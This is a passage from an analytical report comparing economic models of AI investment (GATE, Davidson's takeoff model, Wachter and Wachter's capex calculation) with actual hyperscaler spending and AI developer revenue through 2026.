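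Investor uncertainty had a larger effect. In this test, the planner gave equal chances to AI eventually doing every task and to automation stopping at 30% of tasks. Together with the R&D wedge, this lowered AI investment in 2025 from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still around $16 trillion, or 30 to 60 times the actual amount.

This scenario may understate investors' doubts. Even the bad outcome triples the automated task share, from 10% to 30%, and many investors would give full automation much less than even odds. Lower odds would presumably reduce investment further, but Erdil notes that uncertainty might also lead people to invest a lot at the start to find out whether full automation is possible. In GATE this information is expensive, because the two outcomes look identical until training passes the level needed for 30% automation. That level is more than a million times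 the effective compute of the largest training run at the start of 2025.

Another optional setting stops displaced workers from moving to tasks that AI can't yet do. Potlogea and Ho include it in a scenario for economic growth, but the 15% figure doesn't depend on it.

### Underinvestment or a wrong model?

Potlogea and Ho take the gap between GATE's $25 trillion and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. If GATE is even close to right, they write, current investment is too conservative rather than a bubble. They find it "hard to pin down the main culprit" for the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. Investors may fear future regulation or punitive taxes on unusually high profits, or doubt that robots will become cheap enough to automate physical work. People may also follow the crowd or assume that the future will resemble the past. Potlogea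 and Ho also accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

Some of these explanations fit the underinvestment reading better than others. If investors are merely following the crowd, the world would gain from more spending, but if they have correctly noticed that robots are expensive, GATE's figure is too high. The launch post leans towards the robot explanation, because it connects the unrealistic $20 trillion with GATE's assumption that AI never needs robots.

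Golub points out in his review that, if markets are sufficiently complete, a market would also produce the planner's solution, apart from the effect of research benefits that spill over to others. Markets are complete, roughly, when people can trade and insure against everything that matters, including events far in the future. But allowing for research spillovers barely changed GATE's result, so either real markets are missing something else that matters a lot, or the model is wrong.

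Real markets are incomplete. A company can't sell its share of the gains from full automation to the people who will enjoy them in 2040, and lenders won't provide trillions of dollars against profits that may never appear. These problems could explain why companies invest much less than the planner. But they would have to be extremely severe to explain a 50-fold gap, since the largest technology companies could already borrow tens of billions of dollars in a single quarter.

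Golub also questions whether more AI research would be good for society. He mentions political instability and the possible loss of control over weapons and biological hazards. Companies wouldn't bear most of these harms, and GATE omits them because its planner counts only consumption. He adds that companies racing for a monopoly may invest too much in the short run. A planner who considered all this might want less AI research than the market provides. Potlogea and Ho agree that their case for more investment has to be weighed against such harms.

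The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin are more sceptical of GATE itself. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), an episode of their podcast, they give its growth forecast for 2027 about a one in a thousand chance of coming true. They also object that Epoch AI gives little justification for the shape of the curve that links computing power to automation. They call the curve S-shaped. It is actually a straight line on a logarithmic scale with a flat stretch at each end, but their objection applies to either shape. The objection is especially serious for investment, because the model's planner commits almost a quarter of world output based on this curve, and nobody has measured most of the curve.

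Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks GATE is too conservative about AI progress, while other critics think it is too optimistic. In his review, published as Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he praised how GATE models money from automation flowing into new chip factories. But he called some of its assumptions about AI progress "fatal" because, in his view, they amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median forecast.

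Greenblatt's corrections might not make the gap larger. More capable AI would raise the reward for reaching full automation early, which favours more investment. But if AI can quickly improve its own software, full automation may require far less hardware, and spending trillions on chips in the first year would make less sense.

At least one part of the $25 trillion seems to result from a modelling error. GATE treats construction delays as extra costs. Its two-year timescale comes from the time it takes to build a chip factory, yet its cost equation assumes that spending enough money always produces more hardware within the year. No amount of money in January 2025 could have built a working chip factory by December. A planner facing real construction times would still start new factories early, but couldn't get them finished within the year by spending more. Erdil makes a similar point about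 power plants, where spending twice as much may not bring completion much closer. The GATE paper acknowledges that electricity supply and chip manufacturing could limit expansion in ways that its cost equation misses.

When Epoch AI starts from these physical limits, it gets much smaller numbers. Its 2024 report projected that production of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year, and put the cost of a computing cluster for the largest feasible training run in 2030 at hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* also projects that frontier models will need hundreds of billions by then, and argues that AI revenue would justify this spending if it keeps growing at its current rate. These are costs for individual models and clusters, so they aren't directly comparable with a global total. Erdil doesn't expect companies to behave like GATE's planner. Unless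 AI starts to transform the economy first, he thinks growth in computing power will have to slow by about 2030, because companies will run short of money and of willingness to spend it.

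## How does Davidson's model, which assumes a spending path, compare with events?

AI spending has grown much faster than Davidson's Full Takeoff Model assumed in 2023. If the trend in training compute has held, the largest training run in mid-2026 is about five times as large as the model's default settings imply. The model includes a surge in spending, called the "wake-up", but AI was probably far from meeting the model's condition for it when the real surge began in 2024.

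### The spending rule

Davidson's spending rule applies assumed growth rates to two quantities:

spending on the largest training run = world spending on computing power × share used in that run

The *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's full account of the model, starts from July 2022. The largest publicly known training run at the time, for Google's language model PaLM, had used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $10 million. Davidson guessed that the largest run in 2030 would cost about $4 billion, or 400 times as much. He expected world spending on computing power to grow only fivefold by then, so the share going to the largest run would have to grow 80-fold.

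The wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, or about $3 trillion of work a year. Davidson expects governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies to recognise AI's potential by then and to expand investment about as fast as they can.

The table converts the report's continuous growth rates into yearly ones.

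| | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on computing power | about 22% a year | about 25% a year | 10% of gross world product |
| Share used in the largest run | about 73% a year until 2030, then none | doubles or triples each year | 10% |
| Human investment in chip research | about 4% a year | about 19% a year | 3% of gross world product |
| Human investment in software research | about 22% a year | about 28% a year | none stated |

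Some of these entries are uncertain because Davidson gives different figures in different places. In one passage of the report, the share grows tenfold every two years after the wake-up, but the report's summary of the same estimates implies a doubling each year. The ceiling on chip research is 3% of world output in the full report but 1% in Davidson's shorter summary. Davidson calls the numbers in this part of the report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

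Research spending then determines how fast chips and algorithms improve. In the data Davidson used, each doubling of total past spending on chip research came with about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys. For software, progress in image recognition suggested 2.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research. He halved this to 1.25 because he thought researchers progress faster on a benchmark they can test against constantly than on something nobody has built.

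### The default path to 2026

July 2026 is halfway from 2022 to 2030, so the cost of the largest run should have grown by a factor of 20, the square root of 400, to $200 million. Before the wake-up, the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every three years, or grows by a factor of 2.5 over four years. The largest run should therefore use 50 times as much computing power as PaLM, or 10^26 FLOP. Better algorithms multiply this by about 2.7, so effective compute grows roughly 140-fold.

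AI itself contributes almost nothing to this result. Davidson thought that AI in 2023 could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, and at that level the feedback from automation to research and output is negligible. A comparison in 2026 therefore tests a few assumed growth rates rather than the feedback loop, which is the main reason for having the model.

The model's starting values include PaLM's size and cost, the $20 billion market for AI chips, and the roughly $80 billion spent each year on chip research. Data from after June 2023, when Davidson published the summary, are held out for testing. Davidson also put a forecast into the model, a $4 billion training run in 2030. If that forecast turns out wrong, he misjudged spending, but the equations could still be right.

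| | 2022 starting value | Path assumed for mid-2026 | Estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in the largest run | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | about 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Cost of the largest run | $10 million | $200 million | about $1 billion |
| World spending on AI chips | $20 billion a year | about $77 billion a year | $470–670 billion a year, including other server and networking equipment |

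The first estimate extends a trend and does not measure a particular training run. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, the computing power used in training has grown about fourfold a year. Four years of growth at that rate, starting from PaLM, gives 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The same trend gives about 6 × 10^25 FLOP for the start of 2025, close to the 5 × 10^25 that GATE uses for that date. Epoch AI produced both figures, however.

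If chips improved at the pace Davidson assumed, a training run using about 250 times as much computing power as PaLM's would cost about 100 times as much. The true cost could easily be half or double that.

The report extrapolated that the chip market would grow 15-fold by 2030, which implies a little under fourfold growth by 2026. The 2026 estimate is two thirds of the $700 billion to $1 trillion of AI investment, roughly the share spent on servers and networking. Servers contain more than AI chips, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but this can't explain a difference of at least sixfold.

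The gap in the size of training runs may not keep widening. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. The trend would reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in their size would fall from fourfold to about 2.9-fold, close to the 2.7-fold in Davidson's default path. Developers could avoid the slowdown by using more chips at once.

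### Did the wake-up come early?

The growth in total spending since 2024 looks like a wake-up, and a stronger one than Davidson modelled. The hyperscalers' capex has grown by more than 50% a year, while the model assumes that world spending on computing power grows by 25% a year after the wake-up.

Davidson chose that rate by asking how fast the world could make more chips if it tried very hard. His comparisons included munitions production in the Second World War, the revenue of the chip manufacturer TSMC and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. The *Takeoff speeds report* says a continuous rate above 40%, or about 49% a year, would be surprising. Hyperscaler capex has grown faster than that every year since 2024.

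Davidson could still be right about manufacturing. "Spending" in his model stands for the number of chips, and he deliberately ignored the possibility that high demand would raise their price. Some of the recent capex pays for higher prices. AI companies can also take over factory capacity that used to serve other customers, and the steep rise in consumer memory prices suggests they have. Davidson mentions this kind of displacement as a reason not to read too much into the growth of the AI chip market. Total chip output may therefore have grown much more slowly than AI spending.

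The real surge also differs from the modelled one in where the money went. In the model, the share of computing power used in the largest run at least doubles each year after the wake-up until it reaches 10%. By the rough figures above, the largest run cost 0.05% of a year's spending on AI chips in 2022 and costs about 0.2% of spending on AI hardware in 2026, so its share has grown by about 40% a year. Most of the new hardware must be used for other things, such as serving customers, running experiments or training smaller models.

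That leaves room for one company to increase the size of its training runs very quickly. The report describes a scenario in which a single buyer buys most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and trains a model using 100 times as much computing power as any before it. This is one of the main routes to a very fast takeoff in Davidson's model, and it uses chips that manufacturers already know how to make. On these figures, the largest run could still grow about 50-fold before reaching the 10% ceiling.

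It is harder to say whether the surge came before AI could automate 6% of tasks, because nobody measures that share directly. By Davidson's yardstick, AI would have to add about $500 billion a year to world output to have automated 1% of cognitive tasks. In 2023, he estimated the AI market at $10–100 billion. The automated share would have had to rise from below 1% to 6% in about a year for the 2024 surge to satisfy his condition. That seems unlikely, but his condition concerns what AI could do with up to a year of adjustment, which current sales don't measure.

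In the model's default settings, AI can automate 5% of tasks once the largest training run reaches about 4 × 10^30 FLOP of effective compute, and 6% requires slightly more. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a later talk on the same subject, describes better algorithms as comparably important to the fourfold annual growth in training compute. If algorithms did contribute another factor of four a year, the largest run in mid-2024 would have had about 5 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. The 5% threshold is more than 7,000 times higher. Davidson estimates that letting AI systems think for longer could reduce the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but even a thousandfold reduction in the 5% threshold would have left that run too small.

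If the default thresholds are roughly right, investors increased their spending long before the model's condition for a wake-up was met. Davidson's explanation of the wake-up allows for this better than his equation does. He expected impressive demonstrations to attract investment well before AI produced trillions of dollars of value, and he guessed this would happen at 6%.

### Why spending reveals little about automation

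Before the wake-up, the model's spending rule does not depend on how hard tasks are to automate. Making the requirement for full automation a thousand times higher would not change the spending path before then. Even a perfect match with actual spending up to that point would therefore not have been evidence about the automation thresholds.

The time between partial and full automation in Davidson's model depends heavily on the assumed compute thresholds. By default, AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks requires 10^32 FLOP of effective compute and AI that can perform all of them requires 10^36, a gap of 10,000 times. In a simplified calculation without feedback from automation, Davidson finds that rising investment crosses this gap in about eight years. With the same investment, crossing a gap of 100 times takes two or three years.

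Davidson estimates the size of the gap from evidence unrelated to spending. The improvement from the language model GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests a factor of about 100,000, while the relationship between brain size and ability in people and animals suggests only about 100. He settles on 10,000 but considers anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

The date of the wake-up provides some information, but it depends on how much effective compute AI needs to automate a given share of tasks and how large that share must be before investors react, neither of which is known. The model can fit a surge in 2024 if we keep the 6% condition and lower the compute thresholds by a factor of several thousand, or if we keep the thresholds and let demonstrations trigger the wake-up instead. Spending data fit both versions, but lower thresholds would make full automation look much closer, while a different trigger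 need not change the requirements for it.

A third way to make the model match an early surge in spending is to widen the gap between the requirements for 20% and full automation. The model's code derives the thresholds below 20% from that gap, so widening it lowers the requirements for the first few per cent. If full automation requires 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, while the requirement for 20% stays at 10^32, the requirement for 5% falls about twelvefold and the wake-up comes sooner. An early surge could thus count as evidence that full automation is harder than Davidson thought. But that inference comes entirely from the shape he chose for the curve, and nothing in the spending data supports it, so the match would mean little.

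This uncertainty also affects Davidson's headline forecasts. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median date of 2045 for AI that could readily automate all cognitive labour. In the simulations that reached full automation before 2100, the median time to get there from 20% automation was 3.6 years. The June 2023 summary gives slightly different medians, 2043 and 2.9 years. After allowing for the model's limitations, Davidson put his own median for the time between 20% and full automation at 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. Coefficient Giving, which published the summary under its former name, Open Philanthropy, now warns that parts of the summary may be outdated.

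When Davidson reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP for full automation instead of 10^36, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034 and the takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. Faster growth in inputs would also bring the date forward. Using the measured 2.5 doublings for software, instead of the halved figure, would move it about three years earlier. The 2045 forecast therefore looks late if the thresholds are right, but the spending data can't be used to check whether they are.

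Davidson acknowledges that the model leaves out firms' incentives to invest and relies on "hacky assumptions" about spending before and after the wake-up. He notes that the money for this spending could come from reinvested revenue or from outside investors impressed by demonstrations, but the model represents neither. So it can't produce a slump after disappointing sales, or a pause because lenders want higher interest rates. In the model, spending follows the same path whether AI developers capture half of the value they create or a hundredth.

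## What productivity gain would justify the investment actually made?

Wachter and Wachter calculate that the hyperscalers' capex from 2024 to 2027 makes sense only if AI capital has become about 2.7 times as productive as before the boom. Unlike Davidson's spending rule, this calculation depends on what companies expect to earn. The factor of 2.7 applies only to the AI sector, which starts at about 3% of the US economy, so the implied rise in GDP is only about 5%. Other plausible inputs give factors from about 2 to more than 4.

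### What a dollar of AI capital has to earn

The AI sector's yearly output depends on its capital stock K and its productivity z:

output = z^(1 − α) × K^α

The exponent α is capital's share of output, which Wachter and Wachter set at one third. Output in the rest of the economy follows the same kind of formula, but without productivity booms.

The marginal product of capital is the extra yearly output from one more dollar of it. It falls as K grows, because each new data centre adds less than the one before. A company keeps building until the marginal product has fallen to the user cost:

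α × (z/K)^(1 − α) = required return + depreciation

Wachter and Wachter assume that investors in AI require a return of 15% a year and that AI capital loses 25% of its value each year. A dollar of AI capital therefore has to earn 40 cents a year after the company pays for staff and electricity. Other capital has a required return of 5% and depreciation of 7%, so a dollar of it has to earn only 12 cents.

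The left-hand side of the equation depends only on the ratio of z to K. If productivity doubles, the capital stock must also double before the marginal product falls back to 40 cents. Desired capital therefore rises in proportion to productivity, so we can infer how much more productive companies think capital has become from how much more of it they want.

### From $2.5 trillion of capex to a factor of 2.7

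The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If that was just enough to replace the quarter of their AI capital that wore out or became obsolete each year, that capital was worth $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion.

Now suppose that productivity rose by a factor f shortly before 2024. In the simplest version of the model, companies expand the stock to f times its old size within a year and then only replace what they lose. In the first year they spend 620 × (f − 0.75), because three quarters of the old stock is still there. In each of the next three years they spend 620 × 0.25 × f. Actual and projected capex for the four years comes to $2,452 billion, so:

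f = (2452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The stock grows from $620 billion to about $1.67 trillion. At 40 cents a year for each dollar of stock, it has to earn about $670 billion a year, compared with about $250 billion before the boom.

"Productivity" here covers anything that raises what a dollar of AI capital earns, including cheaper chips and customers who will pay more, so the 2.7 does not measure how much better AI systems have become. If a dollar buys 27.5% more computing power each year, as in GATE, cheaper chips alone would raise z by a factor of about 1.6 over four years.

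In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter says that the companies' earnings need to rise by roughly the same factor as productivity, and that this should happen by 2030, though she allows that the gain may come as late as 2034. Waiting until 2034 would be expensive. At 25% annual depreciation, only 13% of the hardware in place at the end of 2027 would be left by the end of 2034, so companies would have to buy most of it again before it paid off.

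### How much the factor depends on the inputs

Wachter and Wachter's *AI transition calculator* provides a spreadsheet for trying other inputs. The hand calculations in the table below change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Productivity factor |
|---|---|
| As published | 2.7 |
| AI capital lasts six years | 2.3 |
| AI capital lasts three years | 3.0 |
| Latest guidance for 2026 and forecasts for 2027 | 2.8 |
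| Latest guidance for 2026, no growth in 2027 | 2.5 |
| xAI and the neoclouds included | 2.9 |
| Half of the capex in 2022 was not for AI | 4.4 |
| Required return rises from 15% to 20% | 3.2 |

It is unclear from the companies' own accounts how long the hardware lasts. Before 2022, large technology companies usually depreciated servers over three or four years. Microsoft and Alphabet then moved to six years and Meta to five and a half. Amazon also moved to six but went back to five for some equipment in 2025, citing the pace of AI development.

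Wachter and Wachter also consider a case in which buildings and power equipment last 20 years and computers last five. Average depreciation is then 15% a year, and the factor falls to 2.2. They still prefer 2.7, because they regard the boom as a real change that shouldn't depend on accounting conventions. But 2.7 assumes depreciation of 25%, so anyone who believes the 15% figure should use 2.2.

Newer capex figures barely change the factor, which is 2.8 with about $800 billion for 2026 and $1.14 trillion for 2027. Goldman Sachs strategists expect the five companies to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, which also gives a factor of 2.8, according to *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026), a report in the Arabic newspaper الاقتصادية. Oracle has moved furthest from the June forecast. Its capex was $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026, according to Stan's *Oracle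 spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* (2026), and $28.5 billion in the following quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St. It spent about $64 billion in the nine months to August, almost as much as Wachter and Wachter had forecast for twelve months.

However, 2027 accounts for 44% of the published total, and nobody has spent that money yet. If capex stopped growing after 2026, the factor would be 2.5.

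The largest change in the table comes from changing the 2022 baseline. If only half of the $155 billion was for AI, and the other half, for things like warehouses, continued unchanged, the starting stock of AI capital is $310 billion. The same surge in spending is then a much larger proportional increase, and the factor rises to 4.4.

The effect on GDP doesn't change, because output in the model depends on how many dollars of capital companies add, and that depends only on how far capex exceeds its old level. Either way, they add about $1.05 trillion of capital, which produces about $1.26 trillion a year, or 5% of the model's starting GDP. That makes the 5% more robust than the factor of 2.7, which gets most of the attention.

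The required return, by contrast, cancels out of the factor if it stays constant, but it still changes the GDP effect. Wachter and Wachter use 15%, from a published range of 10–25%. The added capital raises GDP by 4.6% at a required return of 10% and by 6.5% at 25%, so assuming a higher return implies that AI must produce more.

### Why has investment accelerated?

The model can be tested against the timing of capex, but not the total, and the simple version fails this test. It predicts that companies would spend $1.2 trillion in 2024 and about $420 billion in each of the next three years. Actual capex was $226 billion in 2024 and has risen steeply every year since.

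Adding adjustment costs, the usual remedy, would spread the spending over several years, but investment would still surge at first and then slow. This is because the gap between actual and desired capital, and so the incentive to build, is largest right after a single jump in productivity. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that standard adjustment costs would produce this pattern of investment at any speed of adjustment, "whereas the data show acceleration".

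The projections assume, without solving the problem, that from 2029 companies close one third of the remaining gap each year. If the same rule had applied from 2024, capex would have been about $505 billion that year and would have fallen gradually to about $440 billion by 2027. The rule makes the projected paths smoother, but it doesn't describe the years for which there are data.

The acceleration may have happened because companies decided early to expand and have had to wait for chips, buildings and power. Wachter and Wachter suggest that future models should include manufacturing lead times and power infrastructure. Managers may also have become more optimistic each year, in a series of smaller jumps rather than one jump before 2024.

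In both cases, 2.7 is probably too low for what managers believed by 2027. The formula assumes that companies bought most of the hardware in 2024 and then paid to replace part of it three times. They bought most of it later, so less of it has worn out. Adding up the stock year by year from the published figures gives $2.16 trillion at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the starting level. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter put the factor at 3.4 to 5.0 if the expansion comes at the end of the period.

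Capex after 2027 should help to separate these explanations. If one early jump is the whole explanation, companies will eventually have the capital they want and will only need to replace it. With no further boom, the model predicts capex of $441 billion a year after 2030, about 60% less than the $1.09 trillion estimated for 2027. If capex instead stayed at the 2027 level indefinitely, it would be seven times its 2022 level, and productivity in the model would have to be about seven times as high too. Even flat spending would therefore imply that managers expected a second boom.

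Capex growth shows early signs of slowing in dollar terms. Capex is set to rise by about $420 billion in 2026, while forecasts for 2027 imply an increase of $340–400 billion. Fitzgerald's figures don't show this slowdown yet, with spending by the four largest companies up 22% between the second and third quarters of 2026.

### Has the gain happened, or do managers only expect it?

Wachter and Wachter treat the capex as a response to a productivity gain that had already occurred before 2024. But companies have to install capital before they know how productive it will be, so the mere chance of a boom also makes them invest. If there is a probability p that productivity will jump by a factor f in the next year, desired capital rises by a factor of:

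[(1 − p) + p × f^(2/3)]^(3/2)

With a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold boom, companies want 78% more capital than they otherwise would. The paper includes this effect only from 2028 and assumes that nobody anticipated it earlier. Wachter and Wachter admit this is unrealistic and say that earlier anticipation would make f "somewhat" lower.

The reduction could be large. If managers already see an even chance of a second boom as big as the first, the capital stock that implied a factor of 2.7 implies only 1.9. In the extreme case, managers would want the same amount of capital even if productivity hadn't risen at all, provided they saw an even chance of a 4.9-fold jump next year. Part of the spending is clearly forward-looking, since Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimates on contracts for chips and computing capacity that customers will start using that year.

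The model offers a way to tell these cases apart. When productivity jumps, output rises before companies add capital. A 2.7-fold boom raises the AI sector's output by 93% straight away, and the rest of the increase follows as the capital stock grows. If the boom came before 2024, the AI sector should have been producing roughly $700 billion a year more, nearly 3% of US GDP, before the new data centres opened. Wachter and Wachter say that the boom is in the investment data "but not yet in productivity data". In their slides they call this consistent with the model because part of the gain has to wait for new capital, but in the model most of the gain comes immediately. The lack of a visible productivity gain therefore fits better with companies investing ahead of a boom they expect.

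### A race, a bubble or a sound investment

Companies may also invest too much because each expects to beat the others. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed that when the winner of a research race takes everything, the competitors together spend more than would be best for them as a group. Wachter and Wachter repeat their calculation for each company separately, assuming it invests as if it will be the only survivor. The implied jump in productivity is a factor of 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that the jump is high even for individual companies.

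This reply doesn't really answer the objection. The average of the five factors, weighted by each company's starting capital, has to be 2.7 whatever the companies believe, because the formula divides the same total among them. A company with a fifth of the market that expects to win all of it might also want five times as much capital without any gain in productivity. This would appear in the calculation as a productivity boom.

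Much of the variation between companies comes from their 2022 figures. Oracle's factor is high because it spent only $5 billion in 2022, and Amazon's is low because its 2022 figure includes warehouses. Microsoft's should be a little higher, because the switch from fiscal to calendar years leaves out $49 billion it spent in the second half of 2025.

A bubble would distort the result in the same direction as a race. Wachter and Wachter give the example of the fibre-optic cables that telecommunications companies laid in the late 1990s, well beyond what customers then needed. Jessica Wachter points out in the Capitol Forum call that those cables are all in use today. Excess AI chips are unlikely to find a use later in the same way, because at 25% depreciation they lose half their value in about two and a half years, while unused fibre could wait much longer for demand to catch up.

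The two papers that address this question most directly disagree less than they seem to. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models investors who temporarily overestimate the return on AI capital. High share prices lead companies to build more. As AI takes over tasks, income shifts towards owners of capital, who save more of it, and this eventually lowers interest rates. If companies have built enough before investors notice their mistake, low interest rates make it worthwhile to maintain the larger capital stock permanently. If investors notice too soon, the capital stock shrinks back. Heavy investment can therefore come from a mistake about returns even though the technology works, and the mistake can still leave the economy richer. Wachter and Wachter's growth prediction depends on managers being right about returns, but some of that growth could still occur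 if managers are wrong.

Other departures from the model would make the factor of 2.7 too low. Wachter and Wachter assume that competition removes all excess profit. Companies with monopoly power would hold back investment to keep prices up, so the same capex would imply a bigger boom. Cautious managers would also invest less than the model predicts. This explains why Wachter and Wachter call the factor a lower bound in one place in their slides and an upper bound in another. It is a lower bound on the gain managers must believe in if their companies earn some excess profit, and an upper bound on the true gain if managers are too optimistic.

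The argument depends on the companies not destroying value overall. A listener on the Capitol Forum call asked whether there was good evidence for this. Jessica Wachter agreed that it was an assumption and said the largest American companies had allocated capital quite successfully over the past 20 years or so. Her interviewer, Teddy Downey, objected that they had grown largely by buying competitors, and that Meta had a poor record with big new projects of its own. Past success is also weak evidence because these companies have never invested on this scale. The model also leaves out a possibility raised by another listener, that companies might expect a government rescue and so be willing to invest for a smaller expected gain.

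### Three scenarios for GDP

To project growth, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold boom in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, so the probabilities below express ignorance rather than evidence. The figures come from the paper's results tables. (Its introduction gives about 40% for GDP growth in the top scenario, but the abstract agrees with the tables.)

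| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed probability | AI share of output | Rise in GDP from AI | AI capex per year after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5.4% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 19.7% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58.2% | $3,192 billion |

These are total increases by about 2030, on top of normal growth. In the moderate scenario, AI adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth for seven years, which Jessica Wachter compares to the IT boom of the 1990s. That gain is still far larger than most economists estimate by adding up the tasks AI can do.

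The dates are too early for the higher scenarios. The table assumes that companies have finished adjusting their capital, but under Wachter and Wachter's rule they complete only about 70% of the adjustment in three years. If a boom arrived in 2030, much of its effect on GDP would come later.

The singularity scenario requires $12.8 trillion of AI capital. Wachter and Wachter convert this to about 1,000 gigawatts of data centres at $12.5 billion per gigawatt, which they note is similar in scale to Elon Musk's forecasts. They also cite an estimate of $40 billion per gigawatt, at which the same capital would buy about 320 gigawatts.

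The moderate scenario depends least on guesses about the future, and Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter review of the paper, describes it as the most useful for decisions. But the scenario counts all of the new output as US output, although many of the data centres are abroad. In the model, the rest of the economy gains nothing from AI, which is an error in the other direction. Jessica Wachter agreed on the call that this makes the GDP figures too low, since cheaper AI services would help other industries too.

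### What share prices say about later booms

Wachter and Wachter use the stock market to estimate the chance of a boom after 2030. In the long run, the return on shares is roughly the dividend yield plus the growth rate of dividends. In May 2026, S&P 500 companies paid dividends of 1.06% of their share prices. Wachter and Wachter assume investors want about 8% a year after inflation, made up of 2.7% from safe government bonds and 5% for the risk of owning shares. Dividends therefore have to grow by about 7% a year.

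A boom raises productivity by 169%, so a boom with probability p each year adds 1.69p to average growth. For this to equal 7%, p must be about 4%, or one boom every 25 years on average. Growth would be very uneven. 44% of the simulated paths from 2030 to 2050 have no further boom, but a few have several, which raises the average. Starting from the moderate scenario, AI raises GDP by an average of 30% by 2050, with 80% of paths between 5% and 58%.

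The 4% boom probability depends heavily on how the required growth rate of 7% is calculated. The dividend yield leaves out the money companies return to shareholders by buying back their own shares. If dividends and buybacks together came to 3% of share prices, the required growth rate would fall to about 5% and the boom probability to about 3%. The calculation also attributes all dividend growth to AI booms. If dividends would have grown by 2% a year without them, the probability would fall further, to about 1.6%.

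The extra 5% return for risk is also an assumption, and investors may accept less. With moderate risk aversion, the paper's own model of asset prices gives an extra return of between 0.4% and 3.5%. That range is for a claim on everything people consume, which is less risky than shares, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 5%. But at 3.5%, the boom probability would be about 3%. High share prices alone don't show whether investors expect fast growth or accept low returns.

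Wachter and Wachter check their model against the AI sector's ratio of share prices to earnings, for which they consider anything from 15 to 35 plausible. With a 4% chance of a boom, the model gives a ratio of about 14 if investors require a 15% return, and 34 if they require 10%. Almost any required return between 10% and 15% therefore gives a plausible ratio, so the check does little to confirm the 4%.

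## Is AI revenue large enough, and growing fast enough, for the models?

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent AI developers, were together taking in revenue at a rate of about $130 billion a year. That is roughly a fifth of the $670 billion a year that planned data centres have to earn in Wachter and Wachter's model. The gap is much smaller for the data centres already in use. If the two companies' combined revenue kept growing as fast as it did in the year to September 2026, it would reach $670 billion in about twelve months, but OpenAI's revenue has been flat since September.

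### What AI developers earn

The table gives revenue for each period and the run rate at the end of it, in billions of dollars. The run rates for 2023 to 2025 are approximate figures from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

| | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 2 | – | 0.1 |
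| 2024 | 3.7 | 6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2025 | 13.1 | over 20 | 4.6 | 9 |
| First quarter of 2026 | – | – | 4.7 | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 6.7 | – | 11.6 | – |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 10.0 | 50 | 17.0 | 71 |
| Latest | – | 50 (November) | – | 81 (October) |

Anthropic's recent figures come from the prospectus for its share sale, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI is still private, so its quarterly figures come from people who spoke to reporters, including the source for The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

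When sales grow this fast, run-rate revenue can be double the past year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, while its run rate at the end of that month was $71 billion. The run rate rose by another $10 billion in October, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (钛媒体, 2026).

OpenAI's run rate involves more guesswork. It reported $50 billion, but four times its third-quarter revenue is $40 billion. OpenAI calculates the run rate by adding its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. That would mean almost $6 billion in September alone, more than half of the whole quarter's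 revenue, so the later figure of $50 billion is easier to believe.

Google and Meta are also large developers, but they sell AI mostly as part of other products and have no comparable revenue line.

### Counting each dollar once

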